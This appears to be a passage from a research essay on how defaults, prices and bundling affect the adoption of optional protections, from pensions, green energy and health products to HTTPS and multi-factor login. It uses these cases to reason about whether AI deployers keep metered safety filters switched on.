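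Employees were much less likely to accept the yearly increases than to stay enrolled. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Choi and colleagues suspect that acceptance was lower than in other data because employees in their sample were more aware of each date. People may keep a default for years if they encounter it only once, but each reminder of its cost gives them a new reason to opt out.

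### Do defaults bind firms too?

Companies configuring software differ considerably from employees choosing a pension. A company can assign specialists to a decision, and somebody usually checks its bills. But someone other than the engineer who picks the setting often pays the bill, and that person may not know what the setting does.

The best evidence on firms comes from Switzerland, where two electricity suppliers made renewable power the default for existing customers, one in 2009 and one in 2016. Customers could switch back to conventional power, which was slightly cheaper. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives the share of customers on the conventional tariff before and after the change.

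| Supplier and customers | Conventional tariff before | Conventional tariff after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% |
| Supplier A, small and medium-sized firms | 97% | 23% |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% |
| Supplier B, small and medium-sized firms | 99.3% | 15.3% |

Firms opted out somewhat more often than households, but most stayed. At supplier A, 71% of firms were still on green power in the sixth year, compared with 80% of households. Large companies could shop around for a supplier, but according to BBC News' *Climate change*, the vast majority also stayed, at an extra cost of around $2,300 a year.

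This case resembles a metered safety filter because customers paid the surcharge on every unit of electricity. *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017) reports that, after the change, supplier B charged firms an average daytime price of 0.12 Swiss francs per kilowatt-hour for green power and 0.11 for conventional, a surcharge of roughly 9%. Bedrock's content filter adds about the same percentage to the price of the example exchange on Claude Sonnet 5.

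Price seems to have had little effect on whether firms kept the default, because heavy users had more to save by opting out but did so about as often as light users. A firm that used 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year could save about 80 francs by switching back, while one that used 100,000 could save about 1,000. The default moved 82.7% of the lightest-using quarter of firms to green power and 82.6% of the heaviest-using quarter. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) likewise reported that consumption had only a weak effect on whether customers accepted the default.

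The same may not hold for a filter, for two reasons. Supplier B cut its prices when it changed the default, so a firm that did nothing paid the same rate for green power in 2016 as it had for conventional power in 2015. Its bill gave it no reason to look at the tariff. More importantly, a filter sometimes blocks a customer's harmless question, whereas green electricity works exactly like any other electricity. The Swiss results suggest that firms will tolerate a small metered charge that is on by default, but we can't infer from them whether firms will also tolerate false blocks.

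Bedrock Guardrails are off by default, so the same inertia would make deployers less likely to turn them on. Fewer than 1% of supplier B's business customers had chosen the standard green tariff before the change, when conventional power was the default and green power cost extra.

### Office macros and storage buckets

Two changes to security defaults come closer to the choice an AI deployer faces, though neither has produced data as good as the Swiss figures. The first concerns macros, small programs inside Office documents that attackers have long used to spread malware. Office already disabled macros by default, but it showed a button that let users enable them with one click. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for files from the internet, so users had to open the file's properties and unblock it there. Microsoft suspended the change in July because of complaints and resumed it later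 that month.

Macros were off by default both before and after Microsoft's change. Microsoft changed how much effort it took to turn them on, a factor that Jachimowicz and colleagues could barely test. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of other file types rose. The fall began before most users had the new block, so it must partly reflect attackers preparing for a change they knew was coming. Proofpoint's figures also don't measure how many companies used the administrator setting that switches the block off.

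The second change concerns buckets, which hold customers' files in Amazon's cloud storage. Buckets were private unless the owner made them public, but owners kept exposing confidential data by mistake. In 2018 Amazon introduced a free setting that overrides any rule granting public access, and in April 2023 it turned the setting on for all new buckets. It didn't change existing buckets, so anyone comparing buckets created just before and just after that date could isolate the effect of the new default fairly well. Amazon has the records for this comparison but doesn't appear to have published one.

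Most owners probably keep the public-access block because few buckets hold anything that strangers need to read. An owner who wants a public bucket, perhaps to host images for a website, only has to remove the block once. A content filter causes more ongoing trouble because it judges every request and will get some of them wrong.

### When defaults fail

Defaults have much less effect when people already have strong views. In one small zone, apparently the municipality with a nuclear power plant, most of supplier B's customers kept the default, but 27% went back to conventional power, compared with 11% in the largest zone.

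People may not switch away from a default if they only weakly prefer something else. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, compared Swiss households' actual electricity contracts with what the same people chose in a survey that had no default. The green default left poorer households paying more for electricity than their survey choices implied. So we can't assume that deployers want the default settings they keep, whether they leave Gemini's filters off or Azure's on.

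Time to think also seems to matter. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, the default made little or no difference when decision times were longer. An engineer hurrying to finish a prototype is therefore more likely to accept the platform's setting than a team preparing for a formal security review. The prototype's settings may remain in place when the product launches.

Repeated annoyance is probably the main reason deployers turn off a filter that is on by default. At the same error rate, a busy product produces more false blocks, and each one gives the deployer's staff another reason to look for the setting that disables the filter. Deployers of busy products are therefore likely to override the default sooner. Permission prompts are more annoying than filters because they interrupt someone even when they work as intended.

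People are more likely to keep a default protection on when it is harder to turn off. With Microsoft's old macro warning, users could turn off the protection in a second, and many attacks relied on persuading them to do so. But making a protection harder to turn off also makes users angrier, as Microsoft found when it removed the button that let them do this.

Raising the financial cost of opting out can also keep people in a default. In the UK, the minimum default pension contribution rose in stages from 2% of income to 8%, and Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs did not increase significantly. Over the same period, the employer contribution that workers lost by opting out rose from 1% of income to 3%. A safety filter billed by usage creates the opposite incentive, because a deployer that turns it off saves money on every request.

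## What charging for protection does to its use

A metered filter often costs a deployer only a fraction of a cent per request. The best evidence on whether such small charges affect use comes from public health, where economists have set the price of a product at random and counted how many people took it. Several of these products also protect the users' neighbors, so the buyer pays for a benefit that goes partly to others, as a deployer does with a safety filter.

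### Deworming pills

*The Illusion of Sustainability* (Kremer and Miguel, 2007) studied a Dutch charity's program that gave Kenyan schoolchildren pills against intestinal worms. Treated children spread fewer worms, and about three quarters of the benefit to society came from this reduced transmission. After two or three years of free pills, the charity began charging families at 25 schools, chosen at random from a group of 50. The fee averaged about $0.30 per child, a fifth of the program's cost. In data covering 1,678 parents, 75% of households took the pills where they were free and 19% where families were charged.

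The size of the fee hardly mattered. The charity charged per family, so parents with several children at the school paid less for each child, but the fee put them off just as much. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because large families may differ from small ones in other ways.

Parents were about three percentage points less likely to have their own children treated for each family they knew from the schools that had started the program early. Kremer and Miguel suggest that these parents had learned how much of the benefit went to other people. Program staff also asked some pupils in advance whether they would take the pills, hoping the promise would commit them. Of these pupils, 98% said yes, but asking them made no detectable difference to how many took the pills. Companies that say in surveys that they would pay for safety may not do so either.

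The fee also did little for the charity's budget. Kremer and Miguel estimate that the net cost per treated child fell only from $1.48 to $1.37. Each family paid about $0.30 per child, but the cost of visiting a school was spread over far fewer children.

### Bed nets, and the argument for charging

People who favor fees argue that free goods go to waste, whereas someone who has paid for a mosquito net presumably wants one and may feel obliged to use it. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. Four clinics served as a comparison group, and the other 16 offered pregnant women insecticide-treated nets at one of four randomly assigned prices.

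| Price of a net | Women who took one |
|---|---|
| Free | 99% |
| $0.15 | 92% |
| $0.30 | 82% |
| $0.60 | 39% |

Even the highest price was only a tenth of what the net cost. Unlike demand for the pills, demand for nets did not drop sharply when the price rose just above zero. One likely reason is that a net protects the woman who sleeps under it and her baby, which gives her more personal reason to pay.

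To test whether paying made people more likely to use the nets, the researchers visited 226 of the women at home a few weeks later. About 62% said they were using the net, and this share didn't clearly vary with price. The women who paid were also no more anemic (a sign of malaria) than other patients, so the fee hadn't directed nets to those who needed them most. Few women had bought a net at $0.60, so the comparison of usage is imprecise. But charging clearly reduced overall protection, since 65% of all the women at the free clinics used a net from the program, compared with 15% at the $0.60 clinics.

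Evidence from Zambia is more favorable to fees. Researchers there went door to door offering a water disinfectant to about 1,260 households at random prices, then gave buyers a surprise discount of random size, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*. The discount separates two explanations for why buyers might use a product more when its price is higher. If paying for a product makes people use it more, those who got the largest discounts should use it least. If a high price instead puts off people who wouldn't have used the product anyway, only the original offer should matter. J-PAL, a research network that runs and collects such trials, reports that the second explanation held. Among buyers, a 10% higher offer price went with about 4% more use, while the amount they paid after the discount made no difference. Total use still fell as the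 price rose. J-PAL's *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products* reports that 76% of households bought the disinfectant at $0.09 and 43% at $0.25.

A small chore can screen out people who won't use a product better than a price can. In a Kenyan trial that J-PAL describes, households had to redeem a voucher to get free disinfectant. This requirement screened out 88% of those who would have accepted the product without using it, and didn't reduce the number who used it.

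When deployers with harmless products skip a metered filter, they avoid its cost and some false blocks, and nobody is worse off. A provider could defend the price on those grounds, as with a fee for nets. But the deployers most likely to pay are those with the most to lose themselves. A company whose chatbot might hurt strangers has no more reason to pay than one whose chatbot can't hurt anyone, unless the strangers can sue or the press finds out.

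### Why this is weak evidence about companies

These percentages should not be applied to deployers. Many of the households in these trials had very little cash, which partly explains their response. J-PAL cites a study in Uganda in which people would pay an average of $2.34 of their own money for a bed net, but more than twice as much after the researchers gave them enough cash to buy one. In India, 52% of households bought at least one full-price net when they could get a loan. When the same researchers returned five years later and offered subsidized nets for cash on the spot, 11% of households bought at least one.

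Price matters less when buyers have money. Kremer and Miguel mention a large American experiment in which a 10% rise in the price of medical care reduced its use by only about 2%. A company that already spends $5,250 on a million requests to a model can afford another $450 for a filter.

The reason for the low demand for deworming pills does apply to AI safety checks. People paid little for a benefit that went mostly to others, and more information didn't change that. Companies may also be deterred by any price above zero, but for a different reason. An engineer can often turn on a free feature alone, while a paid one may need a manager's approval, even if it costs a few dollars a month. I know of no experiment that measures this for AI filters, but if it happens, going from free to one cent would reduce use more than raising the price by another dollar.

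### Free, cheap and metered

People who can easily afford a small price also treat zero as special. Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007), in *Zero as a Special Price*, sold chocolates to people at a US university. When a Lindt truffle was 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss was 1 cent, about 73% of buyers chose the truffle. The researchers then cut both prices by a cent, making the Kiss free, and the truffle's share fell to 31%. The price difference stayed at 14 cents, so a buyer who only compared costs and benefits would have had no reason to switch. The researchers concluded that people enjoy getting something free, beyond the money they save.

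In later work, Zhang, Lane and Grisolia describe earlier studies as inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Fan, Cai and Bodenhausen (2022), in *The boomerang effect of zero pricing*, found in field and laboratory data that a free offer can attract fewer people than a cheap one if accepting it takes a lot of time or effort, or carries some risk. They argue that people who don't have to think about the price look more closely at everything else. A deployer considering a free filter might likewise look more closely at its false blocks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

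In *The Red and the Black*, Prelec and Loewenstein (1998) argued that thinking about a payment spoils the enjoyment of whatever it buys, so people prefer arrangements that keep the two apart, such as a holiday paid for in advance. A taxi meter, by contrast, reminds passengers of the cost throughout the ride.

This may partly explain why many customers choose flat rates that cost them more, which Lambrecht and Skiera (2006) call the flat-rate bias in *Paying too much and being happy about it*. In telephone data reported in slides from a Goethe University Frankfurt research project, 76% of flat-rate customers would have saved money by paying per use, while only 3% of pay-per-use customers would have saved with the flat rate. Customers may also choose flat rates to avoid an unexpectedly large bill, or because they overestimate how much they will use.

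*Purchasing professionals and the flat-rate bias* (Kienzler, Kowalkowski and Kindström, 2021) reports four experiments in which experienced purchasing staff also tended to favor flat rates for a range of business services. This research is more relevant to deployers than the health trials because its participants were professional buyers. The bias was weaker when the flat rate cost more, so these buyers did respond to cost. However, they were choosing how to pay for a service, not whether to have it.

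Bedrock charges deployers by the token for the model and also charges by usage for the safety filter. An engineer who wants to cut the bill can remove the filter, but not the model, without visibly changing the product. A company can also save money by checking only some of an AI agent's steps, and its records would still show a filter in use.

### Security features in the expensive plan

Software companies often put security features in their more expensive plans. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department, after forging logins with a Microsoft signing key. The State Department's security staff noticed the break-in through a log that recorded when someone opened a mailbox item. Microsoft supplied that log only with its more expensive subscriptions, so customers on cheaper plans could not see the same activity.

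Business customers could get the log with Microsoft's top plan, which had a list price of $57 per user per month, compared with $36 for the plan below it. For an organization with 10,000 employees, the difference was about $2.5 million a year. The top plan included many other features, and Microsoft also sold a cheaper add-on, but customers could not buy the log by itself for just the few accounts most worth watching.

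In July 2023, under pressure from the US government, Microsoft announced that it would give customers on its standard plan more than 30 types of log data previously reserved for the premium plan. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. It then turned the new logs on automatically for federal agencies. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published usage figures from before and after the changes, and they would be hard to interpret because the price and the default changed together. The episode shows how a premium tier can leave most customers without a protection whose value they discover only after an attack, although an audit log isn't a safety check.

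Single sign-on (SSO) is a more common example. It lets employees log in to many products through one company account, which the company can protect with a second login step and close when somebody leaves. GitHub, which hosts software code, has charged $4 per user per month for its team plan and $21 for the enterprise plan that includes single sign-on. A company with 50 developers would pay $1,050 a month instead of $200. Critics call the difference the "SSO tax", and one of them keeps a public list of vendors that charge it.

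Vendors have a commercial reason to put single sign-on in their top plans that has little to do with the cost of providing it. Large companies can hardly manage without it, so this identifies the customers who can pay more. The companies left without it are mostly small. *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that price was one complaint, but that small firms also lacked the technical staff to set the feature up. Making it free would therefore help only some of them. I haven't seen data that separate the two groups.

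### Discounts for signed domain names

Internet registries have tried the reverse, charging less for the protected version. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numeric address in the domain name system. An attacker who forges the answer can send them to a fake site. DNSSEC is a set of extensions that lets a domain's owner sign the answers so that other computers can detect forgeries, which mainly benefits the site's visitors.

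In 2012, the registry for the Netherlands' .nl domains began giving registrars (the companies that sell domain names to the public) a discount of about €0.28 a year for each name signed with DNSSEC. Sweden's .se registry, which had at first charged extra for signing, also switched to a discount. Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, found that about 52% of .nl names and 47% of .se names were signed. For .com, .net and .org, which offered no comparable discount, the share was around 1%.

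Price cuts of $0.15 go unnoticed in most company budgets. The €0.28 discount probably had this effect because it went to registrars, some of which manage hundreds of thousands of names and can sign them all at once. For a registrar with a million names, the discount is worth €280,000 a year. Most owners of the names never made a decision about signing. The Dutch discount also arrived within months of an automated system for registering signatures, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the money.

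Chung and colleagues also compared individual registrars, and their figures are about as close as we get to a price comparison for an optional security feature. GoDaddy charged about $35 a year for DNSSEC, and 0.02% of the names it ran had it. OVH, a French company, offered it free to customers who asked, and about 26% had it. The two companies' customers differ in many ways, but it would take a very large difference to produce that gap. (The arrival of free web certificates is a much bigger test.)

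A weakness of discounts is that people do the minimum needed to qualify. Le and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment*, examined signed domain names in countries with discounts and found that many operators fell short of recommended practice, for example in how they managed their keys. A deployer that gets a discount for running a safety filter could set it to the loosest threshold and still get the discount.

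### Twitter's charge for text-message codes

Twitter is a rare example of a company that started charging for a protection its users already had. In February 2023, it announced that only subscribers to Twitter Blue, which cost $8 a month on the web, could keep receiving login codes by text message. Everyone else had about a month to switch to another method before Twitter turned off their text codes. Elon Musk, who owned the company, said fraudulent messages were costing it $60 million a year.

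Few Twitter users stood to lose anything from the charge. In the second half of 2021, 2.6% of active accounts used any second login step, and about three quarters of those, or roughly 2% of active accounts, used text messages. Authenticator apps and security keys remained free and are harder for attackers to get around, so the charge would have improved security if most of the affected users had switched to them. But users who missed the announcement or put off switching lost their second step altogether. Twitter doesn't seem to have released figures showing which happened more often. Such figures couldn't be used to work out how much of any drop in use was due to the price, because Twitter changed the price and the default at the same time.

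### Four ways to charge for the same filter

The earlier example of a deployer making a million requests to Claude Sonnet 5 illustrates the difference between these arrangements. The filter prevents $180 of harm to the deployer but costs it $500 in false blocks. The model costs $5,250 and the filter's fee is $450.

| How the provider charges | Bill with the filter on | Bill with the filter off | Deployer's net result from keeping it on |
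|---|---|---|---|
| Metered price | $5,700 | $5,250 | −$770 |
| Premium tier that the deployer needs anyway | Same either way | Same either way | −$320 |
| Bundled price | $5,700 | $5,700 | −$320 |
| Discount for keeping the filter on | $5,250 | $5,700 | +$130 |

Bundling removes the fee, but this deployer would still turn the filter off because of the false blocks. It would keep a bundled filter only if false blocks fell from about 1,000 to fewer than 360. The discount works here because it compensates the deployer for the false blocks.

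When a safety filter comes only with a premium tier, a deployer that already wants the tier gets the filter at no extra charge, as it would in a bundle. A deployer that wants only the filter is much worse off, because it has to pay for everything else in the tier too. Access to the filter then depends on a customer's size and budget, which may have little to do with how much harm its products could cause.

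Someone has to pay for the filter in every case. If it is bundled with an expensive model, customers might not notice the added cost, but bundling would at least double the price of the cheapest models and give deployers that use them a good reason to switch providers. The discount costs the provider even more, because the provider collects the extra $450 only from deployers that turn the filter off.

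## Web encryption: how an optional cost became the normal setting

Free web certificates show what happens when the price of a protection falls to zero across almost an entire industry. HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Over plain HTTP, anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read the pages or alter them on the way. HTTPS prevents both. It also lets the browser confirm that it has reached the real site. For this, the site needs a certificate, which is a digital file issued by an organization that browsers trust (a certificate authority).

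Website owners paid for and installed the certificates needed for encryption, but visitors got most of the protection. An online shop had its own reasons to encrypt card numbers, but a recipe blog had little reason to encrypt its pages, even though an attacker could insert malware into them on their way to a reader. The blog's owner was in much the same position as an AI deployer whose safety filter mainly protects strangers.

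### What held sites back

In 2015, a one-year certificate from the five largest paid authorities cost $178 on average, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. The cheapest of the five charged $69, so a web host with a million small customers would have paid $69 million at list price to cover them all. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour, and the work had to be repeated every year or so. Owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse, and visitors to those sites could then see a browser warning.

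Site owners also expected encryption to slow their pages down, though on modern equipment the delay was negligible. At a Google conference in 2017, the technology site CNET said it had worried about speed, search rankings and advertising prices. According to a live blog by Justia, all three improved after CNET switched to encryption. Google presumably chose companies whose switch had gone well, so CNET's results may not be typical.

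The worry about embedded content was better founded. Browsers often block an unencrypted ad or script on an encrypted page, so a news site could break its pages by switching to encryption before its advertisers did. Rakuten, a Japanese company with many separate websites, first switched the ones that supplied images and video to the others. By April 2017, it had switched 80% of its sites.

### What changed between 2014 and 2018

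In August 2014, Google began to favor encrypted sites in its search results. The digital rights group EFF quoted Google as calling this a "very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of searches, though Google said it might strengthen the signal later.

The next month, Cloudflare, a company that relays websites' traffic to speed them up and protect them from attacks, turned on HTTPS for all its customers, including 2 million sites on its free plan. In *Introducing Universal SSL*, Prince estimated that this would double the number of encrypted sites on the internet in a day. The change encrypted traffic between visitors and Cloudflare's servers, but traffic could still travel unencrypted from there to the website. Cloudflare's *The little extra that comes with Universal SSL* (2014) noted that a faster web protocol worked only over HTTPS, so encryption could make a site faster.

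Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on a website's server can request, install and renew them automatically. They last only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018. At that rate, the 538 million certificates it issued in its first three years or so cost it less than two cents each.

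Meanwhile, browser makers restricted what unencrypted sites could do and warned users about them. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, describes how Chrome and Firefox began to require HTTPS for certain features, such as finding a visitor's location. In early 2017, both browsers started warning users about to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. In July 2018, Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure".

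The next table lists each change beside the nearest measurement of adoption. The early figures come from Felt and colleagues, Prince, and ISRG (2019), the organization that runs Let's Encrypt. The later ones come from Aas and colleagues and from Google's browser data, which *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes.

| Date | Change | Adoption around that time |
|---|---|---|
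| August 2014 | Google's ranking signal | About 20% of web traffic on one Japanese network link (January 2014) |
| September 2014 | Cloudflare's free encryption | About 2 million encrypted sites the day before |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens | 39% of page loads (September 2015) |
| April 2016 | Chrome limits location requests to encrypted sites | 30% of the top million sites offer HTTPS, 5% by default |
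| Early 2017 | Password warnings | 40% of the top million offer HTTPS, 10% by default |
| July 2018 | "Not secure" label on all unencrypted pages | 72–95% of Chrome page loads, depending on the platform (2019) |
| October 2026 | Chrome warns before opening unencrypted public sites | About 97% to over 99% of page loads on public sites, depending on the platform (2025) |

These figures don't form a single series. People spend much of their time on a few large sites, so most desktop browsing was already encrypted in February 2017, even though only 10% of the top million sites used HTTPS by default. Many site owners had the protection that month but didn't fully use it, since three quarters of the sites that offered HTTPS left visitors on the unencrypted version unless they specifically requested the encrypted one.

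### Chrome's warning becomes the default

By about 2020, 95% to 99% of page loads in Chrome were encrypted, and the share hardly changed over the next five years. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and concluded that many could switch without much difficulty but had never paid attention to the problem. Many of the unencrypted addresses only redirected people to an encrypted page, so visitors and staff were unlikely to notice.

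Since 2022, Chrome users had been able to turn on a warning that appeared before the browser opened an unencrypted site. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google had turned the warning on by default for everyone. They considered Chrome's "Not secure" label too weak because people overlook it and it appears only after the browser has made the risky connection.

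Google designed the new warning to appear rarely. Chrome shows it once per site and repeats it only if the person hasn't visited that site for two weeks. It also skips local addresses, such as a home router's, which can't easily get certificates. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Users can still turn the warning off.

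Google couldn't have done this in 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted. Warnings before each new site would have led many people to look for a way to turn them off. The strict default became tolerable only after most sites had adopted encryption. Similarly, a provider that wants deployers to keep a strict filter on would probably do better to reduce false blocks before changing the default.

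### Which change did the work?

Low prices alone can't explain the growth. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, with no comparable effect. But it charged for canceling a certificate, and its customers didn't get the automatic installation and renewal that Let's Encrypt later offered. Aas and colleagues argue that automation and a zero price depend on each other. A nonprofit can't give away millions of certificates if its staff have to check each one, and a web host can't easily automate purchases that each require a payment. This is a more practical reason for a zero price to matter than the special appeal of free things to shoppers.

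Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 websites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to about 30,000. Some of those 30,000 had switched from a paid certificate, so the total overstates how many sites adopted encryption because of free certificates.

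The timing also gives some reason to doubt that Let's Encrypt was the only cause of the decline. In the 13 months to February 2017, when its certificates were already free to all, the number of unencrypted sites in this group fell by about 8,000. It fell by about 18,000 in the next 11 months, just after the browsers introduced their password warnings. The warnings may explain the faster decline, but web hosts were building Let's Encrypt into their products over the same period, and these data can't separate the two effects.

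Large sites seem to have moved to HTTPS for other reasons. In 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6% of the encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because the most popular sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. Most of the rise in encrypted page loads therefore came from companies for which $178 a year was never an obstacle. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among large sites to public demand and browser features that required HTTPS, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and website-building platforms. This explanation fits the data, but it's the untested judgment of people who worked on Chrome and Firefox. The ranking signal affected so few searches that its direct effect was probably small, although a site owner who depended on Google might have moved just in case.

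### Sites whose host acted for them

Comparing web hosts gives somewhat better evidence, because they offered encryption on different terms at the same time. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and signed up with several hosts as ordinary small customers to see what it took to get HTTPS. The table covers sites outside the 10,000 most popular.

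| Host | How a small customer got HTTPS | Sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 81% |
| Amazon | Free certificates, with setup depending on the service | 60% |
| Google | Free, and automatic on some services | 59% |
| Digital Ocean | Customer arranged it | 51% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 43% |
| GoDaddy | Mostly for a fee | 24% |
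| None (site ran its own servers) | Owner arranged it | 25% |

The HTTPS rates at Cloudflare and GoDaddy are what you would expect if price and defaults matter, but the rate at OVH is not. OVH installed certificates automatically, yet its customers were no more likely to have HTTPS than Digital Ocean's, who had to arrange it themselves. Digital Ocean rents out bare servers, so its customers tend to have technical skills. Cloudflare sells protection from attacks, so it probably attracts website owners who already care about security.

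A comparison within each host avoids part of this problem. Popular sites usually have technical staff. Among sites that ran their own servers, 44% of the top 10,000 had HTTPS, compared with 25% of the rest. At Cloudflare and OVH, the only hosts in the study that enabled HTTPS automatically without exception, less popular sites were about as likely to have it as popular ones. Automatic setup seems to have made up for the lack of technical staff.

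Making HTTPS easier to set up had no visible effect on adoption when site owners still had to do it themselves. Let's Encrypt's installation tool supported only some types of server software, but Mirian and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether the tool supported a site's software and whether the site had HTTPS. They calculated that if the 20 largest hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption among the less popular sites would rise from less than half to 69%.

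A few hosts made that decision for many sites. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński et al., 2016) found that three hosts, Shopify, OVH and the company behind WordPress.com, accounted for 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates after its first year. Over 90% of Let's Encrypt use at web hosts was on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting, where the researchers had least expected encryption. By 2019, however, the largest hosts that set up certificates for every customer accounted for about a third of the names Let's Encrypt covered.

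Site owners rarely seem to have abandoned encryption once they had it. Mirian and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of sites failed to renew certificates that expired in late 2017, though their sample probably left out some sites that had given up encryption. Among less popular sites, 60% renewed only after the old certificate had expired. Until then, visitors would have seen a browser warning, which gave the owner a good reason to renew. When a deployer's AI safety filter stops running, customers don't complain about it, and they may even complain less overall than before.

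### How safety filters differ

HTTPS encrypts every page regardless of its content. Visitors can get locked out if the owner installs a certificate badly or forgets to renew it, but the owner can solve this with a one-time fix. A safety filter will keep blocking some legitimate requests however carefully a deployer sets it up, so we shouldn't expect deployers to keep filters on as reliably as website owners have kept HTTPS.

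Browsers can also detect a missing certificate immediately, which let companies like Google pressure millions of site owners they had no contract with. Google still does this. According to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), it plans for Chrome to show a full-page warning from March 2027 on sites whose certificates depend on an older type of signing key, so some owners will have to replace theirs. Browsers can't check a chatbot's filter in the same way.

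One certificate covers any number of page views, and a computer can issue it for a cent or two, whereas a filter's cost grows with traffic. Smaller classifiers may lower the cost per check further than AWS's price cut did, but a busy deployer will still notice a small charge on each of a billion requests.

Hardly any visitors want a website to be less secure, but some people who use AI products want the output that a filter blocks. Even if a browser could label a chatbot "unfiltered", the label might attract the users most likely to cause harm.

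## Multi-factor login: from opt-in to requirement

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to log in with a second proof of identity in addition to their password. This can be something they have, such as a phone that receives a code, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. A stolen password alone is then not enough to open the account.

Web encryption requires no effort from visitors, but MFA inconveniences legitimate users, which makes it more like an AI safety filter. Users have to register a phone or an app in advance, find it when prompted at login, and go through a recovery process if they lose it. Several large platforms offered MFA as an option for years before making it a default or a requirement, so we can compare what happened under each arrangement.

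MFA prevents most account break-ins. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer. They estimated that over five months in 2022 attackers broke into about 1% of accounts without MFA and 0.008% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%. Organizations that set up MFA probably take other precautions too, which would exaggerate the difference. But the researchers also examined 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried the correct password, and MFA kept them out of 98.6% of those accounts. In the deployer's rule, r would be close to 1, so weak protection can't explain low uptake.

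### Uptake while it was optional

Twitter offered MFA free to everyone for years before it began charging for text-message codes, but few people used it. The share who did was 2.6% in late 2021, up only slightly from a year earlier, when silversurfer's forum post *Twitter reveals surprisingly low two-factor auth (2FA) adoption rate* puts it at 2.3%. The company, now called X, described the growth as slow in *Account Security* and called low uptake an industry-wide problem.

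Businesses have more to lose than most Twitter users, and many employ security staff. Yet in 2017 only 0.7% of monthly users of Microsoft's business login service had MFA, even counting MFA supplied by other companies. Microsoft (2023) gives the share at several later dates.

| Date | Arrangement for business accounts | Monthly users with MFA |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Optional, at extra cost for some customers | 0.7% |
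| 2018–2019 | Optional and free for all customers | 1.8% after a year |
| From October 2019 | On by default for new customers | More than 25%, partly because of the pandemic |
| November 2023 | Also on by default for many existing customers | Just over 37% |

Making MFA free more than doubled its use but left 98% of users without it. Microsoft calculated that it would need another 50 years to reach everyone at that rate. (A straight line through its figures gives closer to 90.)

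This is some of the best evidence we have on how a price cut affects businesses' use of an optional protection, and it suggests that the cut does little if customers still have to turn the protection on. A price cut might do more for a metered AI filter. Most of the burden of MFA is the work of setting it up and the daily bother to employees, which Microsoft's price cut didn't reduce. A filter requires less work from people, and its fee is a larger part of the total burden.

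In 2024, attacks on customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyzes other companies' data, showed the danger of leaving MFA optional. A criminal group used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of more than 100 customers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that investigators from the security company Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. The affected accounts had no MFA, accepted logins from anywhere, and still used the stolen passwords, some of which criminals had held since November 2020.

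Snowflake and Mandiant warned roughly 165 customers, fewer than 2% of the 9,822 Snowflake had at the time. Other customers may have gone without MFA just as long and come to no harm. Before the thefts, a customer without MFA would have seen little evidence that it was taking a risk, much like a small deployer that runs without a filter. Companies also often use services like Snowflake to store information about their own customers, who had no say in how anyone logged in.

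### What Microsoft's new default did

Microsoft had more control over its consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox. In 2013 it began blocking logins to any consumer account that had no second proof of identity registered after 60 days. Some of its teams expected users to hate this. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80% and that customer retention improved by more than 5%, or by more than 10% according to another of its posts. Both retention figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, but the requirement evidently didn't drive users away in large numbers.

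Business customers set their own login policies, so Microsoft tried promotions first and then the price cut. In October 2019 it introduced "security defaults", a group of settings that includes MFA, and turned them on for new business customers. More than 80% left them on. The rest may still have used MFA, because Microsoft also sells Conditional Access, which lets a company write its own login rules, and recommends it to larger customers.

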